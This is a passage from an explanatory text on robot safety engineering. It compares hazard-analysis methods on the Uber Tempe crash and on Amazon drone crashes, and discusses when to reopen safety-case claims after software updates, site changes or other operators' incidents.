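Amazon's previous model also had two metal prongs underneath that were pressed in on landing and confirmed that the drone was on the ground, but the new model had none. Futurism's *Droning On* reports that Amazon objected to the suggestion that keeping the prongs would have prevented the crashes. Whether it would have depends on how the software would have combined the signals. If the software had cut the power only when both the prongs and the lidar indicated a landing, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the propellers. The prongs would have made no difference if either signal had been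 enough.

Shared incident data can make it harder to spot a software update as the cause of a crash. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to "an AI malfunction" and faulty lidar readings. The software update appears only below the summary, in the monitor's reasons for listing the crashes, so a robot manufacturer looking for failures caused by updates should read whole entries.

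### Which analysis would have named the failure

Each method in the table gets its best case, with somebody competent applying it to the right part of the system:

| Method | Tempe | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| ROBUST fault classes | Discarded positions might count as a programming fault; the braking delay was a deliberate decision | Evolution: the sensor's behaviour changed and the landing logic didn't allow for it |
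| FMEA of the hardware | Nothing, since no part failed | Lidar reports the wrong height |
| SHARD | Predicted path: wrong value; braking command: late | Propeller shutdown: commission |
| Fault tree | Collision needs both the software and a single operator to fail | One false reading is enough to stop the propellers |
| STPA | Operator gets no alert when braking is held back | Software cuts power because it has a false picture of the drone's position |
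| Survey of the surroundings | People cross at the brick path | Rain |

SHARD does best overall because reviewers can ask what happens if braking comes late, or if the propellers stop when they shouldn't, without having to guess the cause. STPA is better for the operator's part in Tempe. The bug taxonomy helps most with Oregon, where it would prompt a reviewer to ask what else depended on the sensor's old behaviour.

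This comparison makes all the methods look better than they are, since it is easy to find the right row once we know what went wrong. Uber's engineers did not need a guide word to discover the braking delay, because they had built it in themselves. They might well have listed "braking: late" in a worksheet, entered "operator takes over" as the protection, and gone on to the next row. The analysis would have been useful only if someone with the authority to stop the tests had doubted this protection. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company afterwards set up a safety department independent of the developers.

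### When to reopen a claim

A safety case applies to one version of a robot in one kind of place. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing an autonomous vehicle's security-informed hazard analysis periodically and whenever somebody updates a safety-related component or finds a new threat or vulnerability. Redoing the whole case each time would take so much work that teams would soon stop doing it. It takes less work to record what each claim depends on, such as a firmware version, a floor surface or a staff routine, and reopen only the claims that depend on something that has changed.

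The size of a software update is a poor guide to which claims it affects. More than half of the repairs in ROBUST changed 12 lines or fewer. A component can also behave differently without being edited, because a package it relies on has changed. Timperley and colleagues point out that ROS has no built-in way to tie a package to particular versions of its dependencies. The manufacturer should therefore compare all the software installed on the robot before and after an update, not just its own code.

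Suppose new scanner firmware takes 0.20 s to report a person instead of 0.12 s, raising the robot's total reaction time from 0.20 s to 0.28 s. This reopens G4, the claim about late braking. The claim still holds for a person standing still, because 0.28 s is below the 0.43 s limit. For a visitor approaching at 1.6 m/s, the field has to grow by 0.08 × 2.8 = 0.22 m, from 2.32 m to 2.54 m, so the old field no longer protects the visitor. The evidence about the lid switch doesn't depend on the scanner, so G6 can stay closed.

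A new site can invalidate a claim without any change to the robot. The delivery robot's case assumes a level floor. If a second hospital has a ramp with a slope of 1 in 12, gravity takes away about 0.81 m/s² of the robot's braking on the way down and leaves 0.69 m/s²:

1.2 × 0.2 + 1.2² / (2 × 0.69) = 0.24 + 1.04 = 1.28 m

The robot would overrun its 1.0 m field and hit a person standing still. Before the first delivery, someone has to walk the new routes and check them against the list of assumptions.

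A familiar site can change within hours. In Tolleson, Arizona, workers put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00 on the morning of 1 October 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. One Amazon drone hit it at about 9:49 (NTSB's *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA*, 2025) and another at about 9:58 (NTSB's *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*, 2025). Amazon's review found no system faults, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*. The safety claim that failed was presumably that the drones would have data on, or detect, any tall obstacle in their path.

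A committee can't reopen a claim in nine minutes, so a fleet needs an automatic rule that applies before any review. If one delivery robot hits something, the others should avoid that corridor until a person has looked at it.

An incident with somebody else's robot can also reopen a claim. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Police had yet to establish what happened. The hospital robot doesn't cross roads, but it could also injure someone without touching them. If a porter stopped a bed abruptly to avoid the robot, the patient could be thrown against the rail. The robot's safety argument covers only the hazard "robot strikes a person", so this possibility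 is a defeater for the assumption that the team has identified all the robot's hazards. The protective stop does not resolve it.

Starship Technologies, which operates the Tallinn robot, blamed night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The company rerouted its robots away from the junction while it investigated. That was a sensible first step, but the claim that the robots recognise a red light at night should be reopened, because it applies to every signalled crossing they use after dark.
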